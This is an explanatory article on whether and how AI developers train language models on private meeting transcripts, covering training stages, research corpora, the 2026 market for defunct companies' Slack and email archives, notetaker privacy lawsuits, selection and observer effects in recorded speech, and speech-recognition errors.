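# Training AI on Meeting Transcripts: What Models Learn from Private Workplace Speech

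## What meeting transcripts are and why AI developers want them

A meeting transcript is a written record of what each speaker said in a meeting. Speech-recognition software now makes most of them. It joins the video call or picks up the audio through someone's laptop, turns the speech into text and marks who was talking. Companies keep transcripts mainly so that staff can check what they agreed. AI developers and their data suppliers have lately taken an interest in workplace records because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and developers have already used much of the text that the public can read.

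That public material, or web text, is slanted because most of its writers knew that strangers might read it. In a budget meeting, people weigh options, bargain, back down in front of the boss, and say things they would never post. Such private deliberation seldom reaches the web. Some investors and AI researchers therefore now claim that meetings contain the unwritten part of how people in an organisation think, and that a model trained on transcripts of them will better understand people and work.

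David Haber, who invests in business software at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the most confident case for meeting transcripts in *Everything is Recorded Now* (June 2026). He compares AI to a new employee, who learns a company's culture, expectations and handling of odd cases by sitting in on meetings, not by being handed the customer database and the company wiki. He argues that AI learns the same way, except that it can attend every meeting. A model that has "ingested" two years of what staff say to each other is, in his words, "simply a better assistant" than one given only the company's documents. His only evidence is Granola, a note-taking application, which he says has better context on his firm's culture and investments than almost any other tool the firm uses. He reports no test. He also calls this kind of software a large business opportunity, which doesn't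 make him wrong but is a reason to want test results.

Rocket Drew's column for The Information, *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs*, describes AI researchers who act on a similar belief, recording what they do in the hope that future models will learn their jobs from the data. They also think of the AI as a new colleague who could read or hear every meeting the organisation ever held and see every decision its staff made on a computer.

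The case for using meeting transcripts combines two hopes. The first is for an assistant that can explain, for example, why a company cancelled a project last spring. That is useful to the company even if the assistant is no better at understanding people. The second, more ambitious hope is that a model trained on many companies' meetings would interpret intentions and norms better everywhere, including in workplaces whose meetings it has never seen. How much a transcript could help with either depends on how the model takes it in.

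### Training on a transcript, or just reading it

Language models begin with next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that really follows is x_t, the model's loss at that position is

−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

which is close to zero when the model gave the right token a probability close to one, and grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to bring down the average loss over the whole text.

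In a made-up transcript, a manager asks whether the launch can still happen in March, and an engineer answers, "I mean, it's possible". The next word is "but". A model that gave "but" a probability of 20% has a loss of about 1.6 on that word (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 80% has a loss of about 0.2. A model could improve from the first figure to the second by working out that the engineer is about to say no politely, or by learning that "but" often follows "it's possible". Much of the disagreement over what models learn from conversation arises because training rewards a good prediction equally whether it comes from understanding the speaker or from a shortcut.

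Developers train models in stages and could use transcripts in any of them. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Meta pretrained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller body of text chosen for quality or subject, so a modest collection of transcripts would make up a larger share of the data there than in pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a small dataset to give it a particular skill or manner. For example, transcripts paired with good summaries could teach it to write minutes.

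In reinforcement learning, the model acts in a simulated setting called an environment. A grader scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For office work, the environment may be a mock company with inboxes, chat channels and files. An old company archive can supply the material for this without the model having to predict its text. For example, the model might have to find out from a meeting record that the client changed the delivery date, then correct the schedule. It would learn to look things up and act on them, but it would learn about deference or bluffing only to the extent that its score depended on noticing them.

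Unlike these stages, retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Software gives the model documents to read when it answers a question. The whole transcript of one meeting may fit alongside the question, but with two years of meetings, a search step first picks out the passages that look relevant. Deleting a transcript from the archive removes it from every later answer, while removing one from a trained model's weights is harder.

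Products that answer questions about meetings can work entirely by retrieval. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested three OpenAI models as meeting assistants by giving each one a transcript along with a question. An automated search over 20 transcripts looked for natural questions that the assistants would get wrong, and a separate model graded the answers for faithfulness and completeness. The strongest model, GPT-5.2-chat, failed on 5.2% of the questions and the weakest, GPT-4.1-mini, on 15.3%. Because the search targeted failures, these rates are a poor guide to how often assistants fail in ordinary use. More than 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrase, unjustified quantities or remarks credited to the wrong speaker. Access to the transcript didn't prevent these errors, and the gap between models suggests that what a model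 learned earlier affects how well it reads a meeting, though the experiment can't show whether training on other meetings would help.

Haber's word "ingested" could mean either training or retrieval. His talk of learning by osmosis sounds like training. But he also praises language models for making speech "structured, searchable, and queryable", which describes an archive that a model consults, and an assistant could do everything he credits to Granola by looking things up. If he means retrieval, his claim is fairly modest and may well be true, because an assistant with access to a discussion should answer questions about it better than one without. But it would not support the idea that meetings teach a model about people in general, since that would require changing the model's weights.

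### The recordings that researchers already had

Speech researchers were collecting recordings of meetings long before anyone wanted them to train chatbots. People still use these recordings, along with one famous email archive, as stand-in corpora, which are datasets studied in place of private meeting transcripts because they are available and similar in some respect.

The ICSI Meeting Corpus contains about 72 hours of recordings from 75 meetings, with 53 different speakers. The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, California, recorded them between 2000 and 2002. They were regular weekly meetings of the institute's research groups, which would have held them without the microphones, and the participants ranged in rank from students to professors. However, the participants knew they were being recorded and could review the transcripts before release and have passages removed,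 so anything that embarrassed someone enough to request its removal is missing. The speakers also came from a narrow range of fields, mostly speech and computer science research, and one of the groups met to discuss the meeting recorder itself.

A European research consortium built the AMI Meeting Corpus a few years later, with about 100 hours of recordings from sites in Britain, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Roughly two thirds of it is staged. Four volunteers play a project manager, a marketing expert, a user interface designer and an industrial designer, and over four meetings they take a new television remote control from first idea to finished design. The speech is spontaneous, with the interruptions and half-sentences of a real meeting, which makes the corpus good for studying how people take turns or reach a decision. It is much less useful for studying what people do when something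 is at stake, because the project manager can't dismiss anyone and the volunteers don't have to keep working together.

Researchers still use these recordings heavily. The 20 transcripts in the Microsoft study came from QMSum, a collection that draws on AMI, ICSI and parliamentary proceedings. Parliaments and city councils publish many meetings, but their members know they are speaking in public. Researchers who need private workplace deliberation keep returning to a few hundred hours of recordings of engineers, students and volunteers.

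The Enron emails make up for some of this but have their own drawbacks. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put Enron employees' emails online in 2003 while investigating the company's conduct in energy markets. The version researchers mostly use has about half a million messages from the folders of some 150 people, many of them senior managers. Unlike the volunteers in AMI, these people had real money and careers at stake, and they didn't write for publication or agree to it. Some later asked for messages to be removed, and the curators did so.

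In 2020 the research group EleutherAI put the Enron emails into The Pile, a public training set of about 825 gibibytes that it assembled from 22 sources. The emails took up less than one gibibyte. EleutherAI included them because its other sources had almost no email, and it wanted models to learn what email looks like. This is a small-scale precedent for the argument that developers now make about meetings, and also for the risks, since models trained on The Pile have repeated email addresses from it. Like meetings, the Enron emails contain rank, bargaining and office politics, but their writers could finish each message without being interrupted and reread it before sending.

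### The trade in company archives

By 2026 AI developers could buy a company's internal messages rather than depend on a scandal to obtain them. Demand appeared suddenly in 2025 as AI labs reached the limits of public and synthetic text, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Failed companies became an obvious source, since their owners want cash and have no business left to protect.

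The buyers mostly want material for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using ordinary software. 朱 (2026) explained in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了*, written for a Chinese financial newspaper, that buyers want a record of how people got the work done. For example, a support ticket records that an employee can't log in, and engineers argue over the cause on Slack, the workplace chat service. An email then gives the fix, and the code repository shows the change. Together, these records form the kind of worked example that hardly exists on the public web.

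Much of this material goes into simulated workplaces, which the industry calls reinforcement learning gyms. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives planning a colleague's birthday celebration as an example of the tasks agents practise there. Surge AI buys data to build such gyms. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reported in July that the data company Mercor had bought Deeptune, which builds training environments. Another supplier, micro1, sells a mock holding company for agents to work in. Its head, Ali Ansari, defends the use of real records by arguing that accurate testing needs the noise of real workplaces. Landymore, who quotes him in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, also asks whether a company that went out of business is the best place to learn how to succeed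 in one. This concern is more serious for a model trained to predict the company's messages than for an agent in a gym, where the designer decides what counts as success and the records only provide realistic background.

Prices vary widely. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026, got roughly $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack, Newsroom America reported. The broker was SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down and opened a data-sales platform, Asset Hub, in April. Brokers who approach companies directly mention far larger sums. WIRED saw pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The same pitches cited more than $45 billion of AI lab spending on private data. Because these figures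 come from sales letters, Miskell's $25,000 is better evidence of what a small company receives.

The largest sale on record is of data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor for the data in August, and a bankruptcy judge approved the $10 million sale in November, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. The archive holds an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so Google paid less than two cents for each. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, among others, remove identifying details, and let an independent assessor check the result. SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying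 data from troubled startups to train its AI models*.

Wilkins (2026) reported in December, in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, that 121 federal lawmakers had criticised the Spirit sale and that a Washington state bill would prohibit selling worker data for AI training, even after the seller has removed the names. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no federal law bans such sales and that employers should get express consent first.

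The number of companies that have sold their messages is less clear than the coverage suggests. Most of the early stories go back to a single Forbes report from April, which credited SimpleClosure with nearly 100 deals over the previous year. Gizmodo described these as data sales that paid $10,000 to $100,000 per company. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* reported almost 100 data sets. Landymore reported nearly 100 deals for defunct companies, which together recovered over $1 million. If each deal was a data sale within Gizmodo's price range, most must have been near the bottom of it, because 100 sales at the minimum price would total $1 million.

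SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* reports that about 100 companies took part, and offers source code and workspace data together or separately. The count therefore probably refers to data sales, but it would include a startup that sold its code and kept its Slack archive. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, while SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, said that 47% of the company's deals included code or data. Every sale on a data platform includes code or data, so Yona must have been counting a wider group of deals, presumably all the firm's shutdowns. None of these figures separates messages from code or identifies meeting data.

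There is much less evidence about meetings themselves. Eight days after the software company Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for its internal data, including transcripts of staff meetings, Slack chats, code records and files. Warmly's founder, Max Greenwald, turned down that offer and the others that followed, 朱 reported. Mercor is also looking for recordings of Zoom calls, and some of the pitches that WIRED saw asked for call transcripts. These examples show demand but not a completed sale. Meeting notes may well have changed hands inside a Google or Notion archive, where people often save them, but the reports don't list what those archives held.

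The data vendor Defined.ai advertises 99,500 hours of corporate meetings in English in its listing *Meeting Recordings*. They range from one-to-ones to daily stand-ups and come with video, transcripts and lists of action items. The collection is nearly 1,000 times the size of AMI. At around 10,000 words an hour, it would contain about a billion words, or only about a hundredth of one per cent of what Llama 3 read in pretraining. A developer who wanted it to make a difference would therefore have reason to use it in midtraining or fine-tuning, where it would make up a larger share of the data. Defined.ai doesn't state in the listing who the speakers were, how it got the recordings or who has bought them. The listing would also look the same whether the meetings were real or staged, like many of those in AMI.

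Buyers expect private conversation to be valuable. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data company Protege, says laboratories have more or less finished scraping the internet and now need real interaction between people. Protege handled at least $100 million of data deals of all kinds in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period a year earlier. Nick Heiner of Surge AI has said that a Slack archive full of varied, detailed conversation can be worth more than all of another company's chats, emails and calendars. But both men trade in this data, and there is little public evidence to check their views against. Newsroom America, in its account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, noted that no company has released a test comparing training on real workplace records with the alternatives. No developer has published an experiment that trains a model on a large private collection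 of meetings and measures what changes.

It is also not publicly known whether the leading developers train on meetings, or at which stage. Google has said it will use the Spirit data to train AI models, which could mean anything from midtraining on it to building a simulated airline office. According to Haber, OpenAI now records essentially everything and has agents stand in for senior leaders at meetings they can't attend, but those agents could rely on retrieval alone, without training on the recordings. The researchers in Drew's column are saving their recordings for models that don't exist yet. The public reports are compatible with a developer training on its own staff's meetings, on recordings it bought, on both, or on neither.

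## Which meetings are recorded, and how recording changes them

Developers can only get transcripts of meetings that somebody recorded, kept and passed on, which creates a selection effect. If staff leave the software running in planning sessions but switch it off before an argument, the training data will contain too few arguments. Recording can also cause an observer effect, in which people change what they say because they know there will be a record. A developer who knew which meetings were missing could partly correct for them, but it is harder to recover remarks that people decided not to make.

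### From the meeting room to the training set

A video call is usually recorded because the host turns the software on or because a guest has a notetaker that joins every call in their calendar. The University of Washington, Chapman University and the University of California, Riverside have barred the notetaker Read AI from their Zoom and Teams systems, UC Today reported. Corporate lawyers have begun removing notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

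Lawyers advise even companies that allow AI notetakers to pause them for certain subjects. *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026) lists legal advice, personnel matters, mergers and security incident response. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) also recommends restricting the recording of sensitive discussions. In these meetings, managers decide whom to dismiss, staff admit mistakes and executives argue over what a company is worth. A firm that follows the advice keeps much of what distinguishes private deliberation from web text out of its transcripts.

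Two recent court cases give firms a reason to follow it. Marathon Engineering dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, in a remote meeting in February 2025. The notetaker Fireflies kept transcribing after she left the call and sent her the transcript, in which a former colleague hoped that her replacement would be a "strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. Later that month the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes over how directors run American companies, issued an opinion in a case where AI transcripts of board meetings differed from the official minutes. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) warns that using a notetaker in a sensitive meeting in effect creates a rival record of it.

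Waninger's transcript exists because nobody remembered to stop the software, so sensitive talk does sometimes get recorded. MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026) reports that people suing the notetaker company told a court it had repeatedly recorded job interviews and medical consultations, even after participants tried to turn it off. Accidents like these would put some of the rarest kinds of conversation into an archive, though a company that notices such a transcript has good reason to delete it.

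The notetaker company's own policy then determines whether it can train on its transcripts. Otter says in its privacy policy that it has "explicit permission" from users who tick a box allowing it to train on their conversations, Michigan Public (2025) reported. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises a complaint alleging that Granola, on some subscription plans, uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* points out that Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that it can't remove data from a model after training. A customer who opts out late therefore protects only later meetings. In August 2023, after customers objected to a change in its terms, Zoom said it would not use their audio, video or chats to train AI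 models.

Whether customers must tick a box to allow training or opt out to prevent it, the account holder decides for everyone on the call. The default would still affect which meetings are collected. A company that trains unless told otherwise will collect meetings from customers who never looked at the settings, who are probably more often small firms and individuals than corporations with legal departments.

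Larger employers can negotiate their contracts with vendors. Thomas and Pregasen advise them to include an explicit ban on AI training, and Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* suggests an agreement that the vendor will use recordings only to provide the notetaking service. Thomas and Pregasen explain that owning the transcript isn't enough, because the contract may still let the vendor develop models from it and keep a version without names.

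An employer that keeps its transcripts away from the vendor may still train on them itself, or sell them when it closes. Thomas and Pregasen recommend short retention periods with automatic deletion, so a company that follows their advice might have only a few months of transcripts left to sell when it shuts down. The buyer may also agree to exclude some of those, as Google did with Spirit Airlines' disciplinary records.

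### The Otter.ai litigation

Training on customers' conversations has become the central issue in the main lawsuit over notetakers. Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued Otter in August 2025 after learning that it had recorded a confidential conversation of his. He had never had an Otter account, and the bot on the call belonged to another participant. The federal court in northern California combined his suit with three others, and on 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee ruled on Otter's motion to dismiss. Such a ruling decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true.

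The Otter case depends on who counts as a party to a conversation. Federal wiretap law generally permits a recording if one participant consents. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and also prohibits outsiders from intercepting a call. Otter argued that its bot only acts for the host who invited it. On that view, the bot is the host's recording device, like a tape recorder on the table, and not an outsider listening in.

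Judge Lee didn't dismiss the case for this reason. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. They could therefore go on arguing that Otter was an outsider listening in. The comparison to a tape recorder fails because a tape recorder's manufacturer doesn't keep the recordings.

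The host's consent is no defence to the federal claim if someone intercepts a conversation in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Judge Lee also found it plausible that this exception applied, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. She allowed claims under an Illinois law on biometric data, because Otter allegedly captured people's voiceprints. She dismissed the claims about unauthorised access to computers, for lack of a loss that the law recognises. She kept only one plaintiff's claim for invasion of privacy, which described a call with a medical provider, because calling a conversation "sensitive" wasn't specific enough. *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (MLex, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

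Some accounts make the ruling sound more final than it was. Clifford Chance says the court held that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Baird Holm's description is more accurate, because nobody has yet proved what Otter did with the recordings.

Courts have also disagreed about similar products. In 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, refused to dismiss a suit against a company that allegedly used callers' conversations to improve its own products. But in January 2026 another federal court ruled for Heartland, a dental company whose phone service analysed patients' calls with AI. Inside Class Actions quotes the court as saying that improving the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. That decision concerned a federal exception for the ordinary course of business, so it doesn't settle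 the question under California's stricter statute.

The potential penalties could change what notetaker companies collect. O'Connell notes that California's law allows $5,000 per violation. By comparison, Google paid less than two cents for each of Spirit's messages. A vendor that feared losing a lawsuit could stop training on customers' meetings or ask every participant for permission.

Asking everyone for consent would be fairer to the participants, but it would introduce another selection effect by favoring small meetings. If each person independently agrees with probability c, a meeting of n people enters the dataset with probability cⁿ. With c at 90%, 81% of two-person meetings would be included but only 43% of eight-person meetings. In practice, people don't decide independently. A junior employee may find it awkward to refuse once the boss has agreed, which would let in more large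 meetings but make the consent less meaningful.

### How far selection can distort the picture

Bayes' rule shows how these filters change what a model sees. Let x be a kind of meeting, such as one with open conflict. Its share of the recorded meetings is

p(x | recorded) = p(recorded | x) p(x) / p(recorded).

The denominator, p(recorded), is the same for every kind of meeting x, so people often write the rule as p(x | recorded) ∝ p(recorded | x) p(x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". A kind of meeting is common in the dataset if it is common in life and people tend to record it.

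Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 meetings contain open conflict, and staff record 30% of those and 80% of the rest. The archive then holds 60 meetings with conflict and 640 without, so conflict occurs in 8.6% of the recordings, compared with 20% of all meetings.

These figures are invented, and there seem to be no published measurements of how often real companies record one kind of meeting rather than another. The arithmetic still shows why the ratio between the two recording rates matters. If that ratio stayed at 30 to 80, recording more meetings of every kind would leave the share of conflicts at 8.6%, and so would buying archives from a hundred companies with the same habits. Later filters compound the effect of selective recording. If the company then deleted half of its recorded conflicts before a sale, and nothing else, 30 would remain among 670 meetings, or 4.5%.

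A developer who knew the rates could correct the distortion by weighting each recorded meeting by one divided by its chance of being in the archive. Each recorded conflict would count 3.33 times and each other meeting 1.25 times, which restores the original 200 conflicts and 800 other meetings. This works only if the recorded conflicts resemble the missing ones. They probably don't, because arguments that people let the software record are likely to be mild. And if a company never records dismissals, the archive has none to weight.

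Some archives overrepresent tense meetings rather than calm ones. An archive from a bankrupt company such as Enron may cover its worst year, with more blame and panic than an ordinary firm would produce. A developer who mixed such archives with notetaker data from cautious, healthy companies could get two opposite biases, with no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Changes in what people say come on top of this. If w is a particular sort of remark, such as telling the boss that a plan won't work, its frequency in the recordings is

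p(w | recorded) = Σₓ p(w | x, recorded) p(x | recorded),

where the sum runs over all kinds of meeting. Selection changes the second factor, and the observer effect changes the first. Suppose that at the same company someone contradicts the boss in half of the meetings with conflict and in none of the others. That is 100 meetings in 1,000, or 10%. Selection alone would reduce the figure to 30 in 700, or 4.3%. If people are also half as likely to contradict the boss when the software is on, it falls to 15 in 700, or 2.1%. Weighting the meetings can repair only the part of this that comes from selection. The rest depends on how people behave when they know of a record, and the best evidence on that comes from a committee of central bankers.

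### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and the Federal Reserve kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. Most members believed that the staff erased the tapes once the minutes were written. Members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when a congressional committee was pressing the Fed to be more open, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew that the public would see the transcripts.

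The earlier transcripts illustrate what private records can add to public ones. The economist Ellen Meade studied the committee's discussions under Alan Greenspan, who became chair in 1987. She found that members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time but dissented in formal votes less than 10% of the time. A model trained only on the votes would have greatly underestimated how often members disagreed.

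Greenspan opposed publication. He told Congress in 1993 that members would stop trying out half-formed ideas, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage tested part of this prediction in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They coded whether each member voiced agreement or disagreement with Greenspan's proposals, and compared the years before and after the change. Members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew people would read the transcripts.

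A comparison of this kind could mislead if something else changed around 1993. For example, the economy might have given members less to argue about. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addressed this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Publicity should affect newer members more because they still have reputations to make, while a change in the economy should affect everybody. The paper used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, to measure what each member talked about and how closely it matched what others discussed.

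The researchers found that publicity had both good and bad effects. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered a wider range of topics and referred more to data, as if they had prepared more thoroughly. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they engaged less in the debate and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. The researchers also measured influence by checking whether other members later took up a speaker's topics. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

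The later transcripts contain better-informed speeches, which is good for a committee that wants good decisions. They also contain less of the arguing that leads from one view to another, which makes them less useful to a developer who wants to learn how people deliberate. The total effect on candour may have been larger than the comparison between newer and experienced members shows, because that comparison can't detect any change that affected both groups equally.

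The committee is a useful stand-in for workplace meetings because its members held real power, differed in status and had met under the same chair before the change. The main difference is the audience. Committee members had to worry about journalists and historians reading their words five years later, while an employee may have to worry about a manager searching the transcript the next day. Thomas and Pregasen warn that some meeting assistants also measure speaking time and sentiment, which employers can use to build engagement scores. But most office talk doesn't interest outsiders, and an employee discussing delivery dates may never think about the transcript.

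The pre-1993 tapes were candid partly because the speakers didn't know anyone was keeping them. Granola takes audio straight from the user's computer without adding a bot to the call, and the people suing it allege that it markets this as a feature. Other participants who don't know about the software have no reason to hold back either, but they haven't consented to its use. Bleicher and Landis report that Granola can show notices in the meeting chat and on the video, but customers have to switch them on. Developers therefore face a conflict, because telling people about the recording is the decent thing to do but may make what they say less representative.

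### When workers know that AI will learn from them

Meeting participants may also worry that the AI model will learn their jobs. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) studied this worry in *Labor as Capital*, using an online experiment on American workers. The revised draft of March 2026 has 971 participants, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The researchers showed a randomly chosen half a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of how people work, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half saw an equivalent video that didn't mention the training.

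The researchers then offered each participant a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. Those who had learned about AI training refused more often (41%, compared with 25% of the others) and were less willing to take part in later surveys at their usual pay. Because participants were randomly assigned to the videos, the information about training very likely caused the difference.

Many participants earn extra money by answering surveys, so an AI system that answers surveys could cost them income. In that respect the test resembles a workplace where staff are training their own replacement. But turning down $10 for old data differs from keeping quiet in front of colleagues, who may mistake silence for ignorance or a lack of interest. The 2025 draft comes somewhat closer to office life. Workers who saw the training video said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to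 leave their work undocumented. They were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody observed them in a meeting.

The paper also uses a formal model to show why holding back could be sensible. One firm and several workers bargain over wages in each of two periods. Each worker decides how much knowledge to contribute, and the firm can use what they reveal in the first period, k₁, to build an AI system. In the second period, that system lets the firm produce α(k₁) even if it leaves a job unfilled, with α(0) = 0 if the workers revealed nothing. The more they reveal, the less the firm later needs a deal with any of them, which lowers their future wages.

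A contract can't easily solve this problem because the firm can't see what a worker knows and so can't pay for each piece of it. In the model, the firm also can't commit in the first period to wages in the second. Workers who don't know about the training contribute all their knowledge and are worse off later, while those who do know hold some back, which reduces output now and makes the AI system worse. Under some conditions, even the firm would do better if it could promise never to train on its workers' data.

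Workers in the survey preferred to own their data individually, with a right to sell it. In the model, this stops them from withholding information, because they can charge for what they reveal, but it can leave them with very little. Suppose a firm could build a system worth $80,000 from recordings of either of two salespeople, or one worth $100,000 from recordings of both. Once one of them has agreed to sell, the other's recordings add only $20,000, so the firm would pay no more than that for them. This is true for each salesperson, so together they can get at most $40,000 for data worth $100,000, and they would get nothing if the recordings were perfect substitutes.

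Under collective ownership, the two salespeople bargain together. The firm loses the whole $100,000 if talks fail, so the salespeople can negotiate over all of it. Cullen and colleagues find that both the workers and the firm then do better than they would without AI. Their model leaves out disagreements among the workers that a real union would have to settle, such as whether a star salesperson should get more than a beginner.

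The workers in this model hide know-how, whereas the Federal Reserve's committee members voiced less disagreement. The difference is important for training data because Haber expects meetings to teach AI how a company handles its odd cases, and the people who know most about those cases would have the most to lose by explaining them on a recorded call. More workers are also learning how employers might use such records. In spring 2026, Meta told thousands of American employees that software would record their clicks and keystrokes to help train AI agents, according to Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise*. The survey figure in the article's headline is self-reported, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

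### Whether people get used to it

Read AI published a more encouraging finding, that people took part more equally in recorded meetings. The company sells a notetaker and benefits from this finding. Any comparison of recorded with unrecorded meetings must also account for selection, since people may choose to record the better-run ones. Even if the result holds, it concerns how much people speak, not how frankly. After 1993, the Federal Reserve's newer members discussed a wider range of topics but also followed the chair more closely, so people can participate more and conform more at the same time.

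Researchers could directly test how recording changes what people are willing to say by switching a notetaker on and off at random in the same team's meetings. No independent study seems to have done this. Such a study would need to run for months, because people might soon forget about the software.

In a Finnish experiment, *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012) put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households and logged their computer and phone use. After six months, most people had become accustomed to the surveillance, including some who disliked it, but they had also found ways to keep certain things private. If office workers do the same, ordinary meetings may gradually return to normal while difficult conversations move to a corridor or a private call. The observer effect would then shrink, but the selection effect would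 grow. Greenspan's colleagues could also have settled their differences before the meeting began.

Lawsuits may also make employees who have grown used to the notetaker notice it again. Hearing about Waninger's transcript might have this effect, and companies that announce every recording, as lawyers advise, remind people of it each time.

The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates has recorded most of its meetings for decades and let staff listen to many of them. Its founder, Ray Dalio, wanted employees to criticise each other openly, whatever their rank, and argued that recordings kept people honest. Bridgewater shows that people can argue on tape for years when their employer rewards them for it. But its employees chose to work at a firm known for this, and those who hated it could leave. Not everyone who stayed was comfortable. In 2016 The New York Times reported on a complaint in which an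 employee called the firm a "cauldron of fear and intimidation". Without unrecorded meetings to compare, nobody can tell how much of the bluntness on the tapes was candour and how much was staff giving Dalio the criticism he had asked for.

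## How a recording becomes training text

Developers usually turn a meeting recording into text before training a language model on it. They use speech recognition to transcribe the words and diarisation to identify who said them. They may then correct mistakes, delete filler, cut the transcript into pieces short enough for the model to process, and format these as prediction examples. The process loses some information, and the software sometimes adds words that nobody said.

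In this invented example, Maya manages a software team, Ben is an engineer and Carla sells the product. Maya asks, "Can we still launch in March?" Ben answers, "I mean, it's possible, but we'd have to skip the security test." Carla says, "We promised the client March." Maya turns to Ben and asks, "So we skip the test?" Ben looks at the table and says nothing for four seconds. Then Carla says, "No, I'd rather tell them April," and Maya replies, "Okay, April." The exchange has six lines and 36 words, and Carla settles the question by changing her position.

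### Getting the words right

Engineers usually measure a recogniser's accuracy by its word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words in a correct transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software substituted, deleted and inserted. If it hears Ben's "test" as "text", that is one error in 36 words, or 2.8%.

Good recognisers are much less accurate on meetings than on audiobooks. Most benchmarks don't show this because they use clips of under 30 seconds, according to Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). *Murmur* (Lee, Kamahori and Kasikci, 2026) reports that three systems run on full meetings from the AMI corpus had error rates of 22% to 30% with headset microphones and 25% to 31% with a distant one. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) reports error rates of 30% to 39% for seven recognisers on 129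 office meetings, each recorded by a single device in the room. The researchers behind the second study work for Foyer, which makes a competing system.

Some of these errors are harmless, since the measure can count an error when a transcript puts two overlapping remarks in a different but equally valid order. The recordings also represent conference rooms better than video calls, where each person usually has their own microphone and the platform can identify whose it is.

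Even a word-perfect transcript would leave out Maya turning to Ben, Ben looking at the table, and his tone when he said "possible". Timestamps can preserve his four seconds of silence, but only if the developer keeps them in the training text.

Recognisers also sometimes fill a silence with words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts it examined from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. In one example, a speaker talks about a boy taking an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, then added a "terror knife" and several killings. Whisper invented more text for people who paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do.

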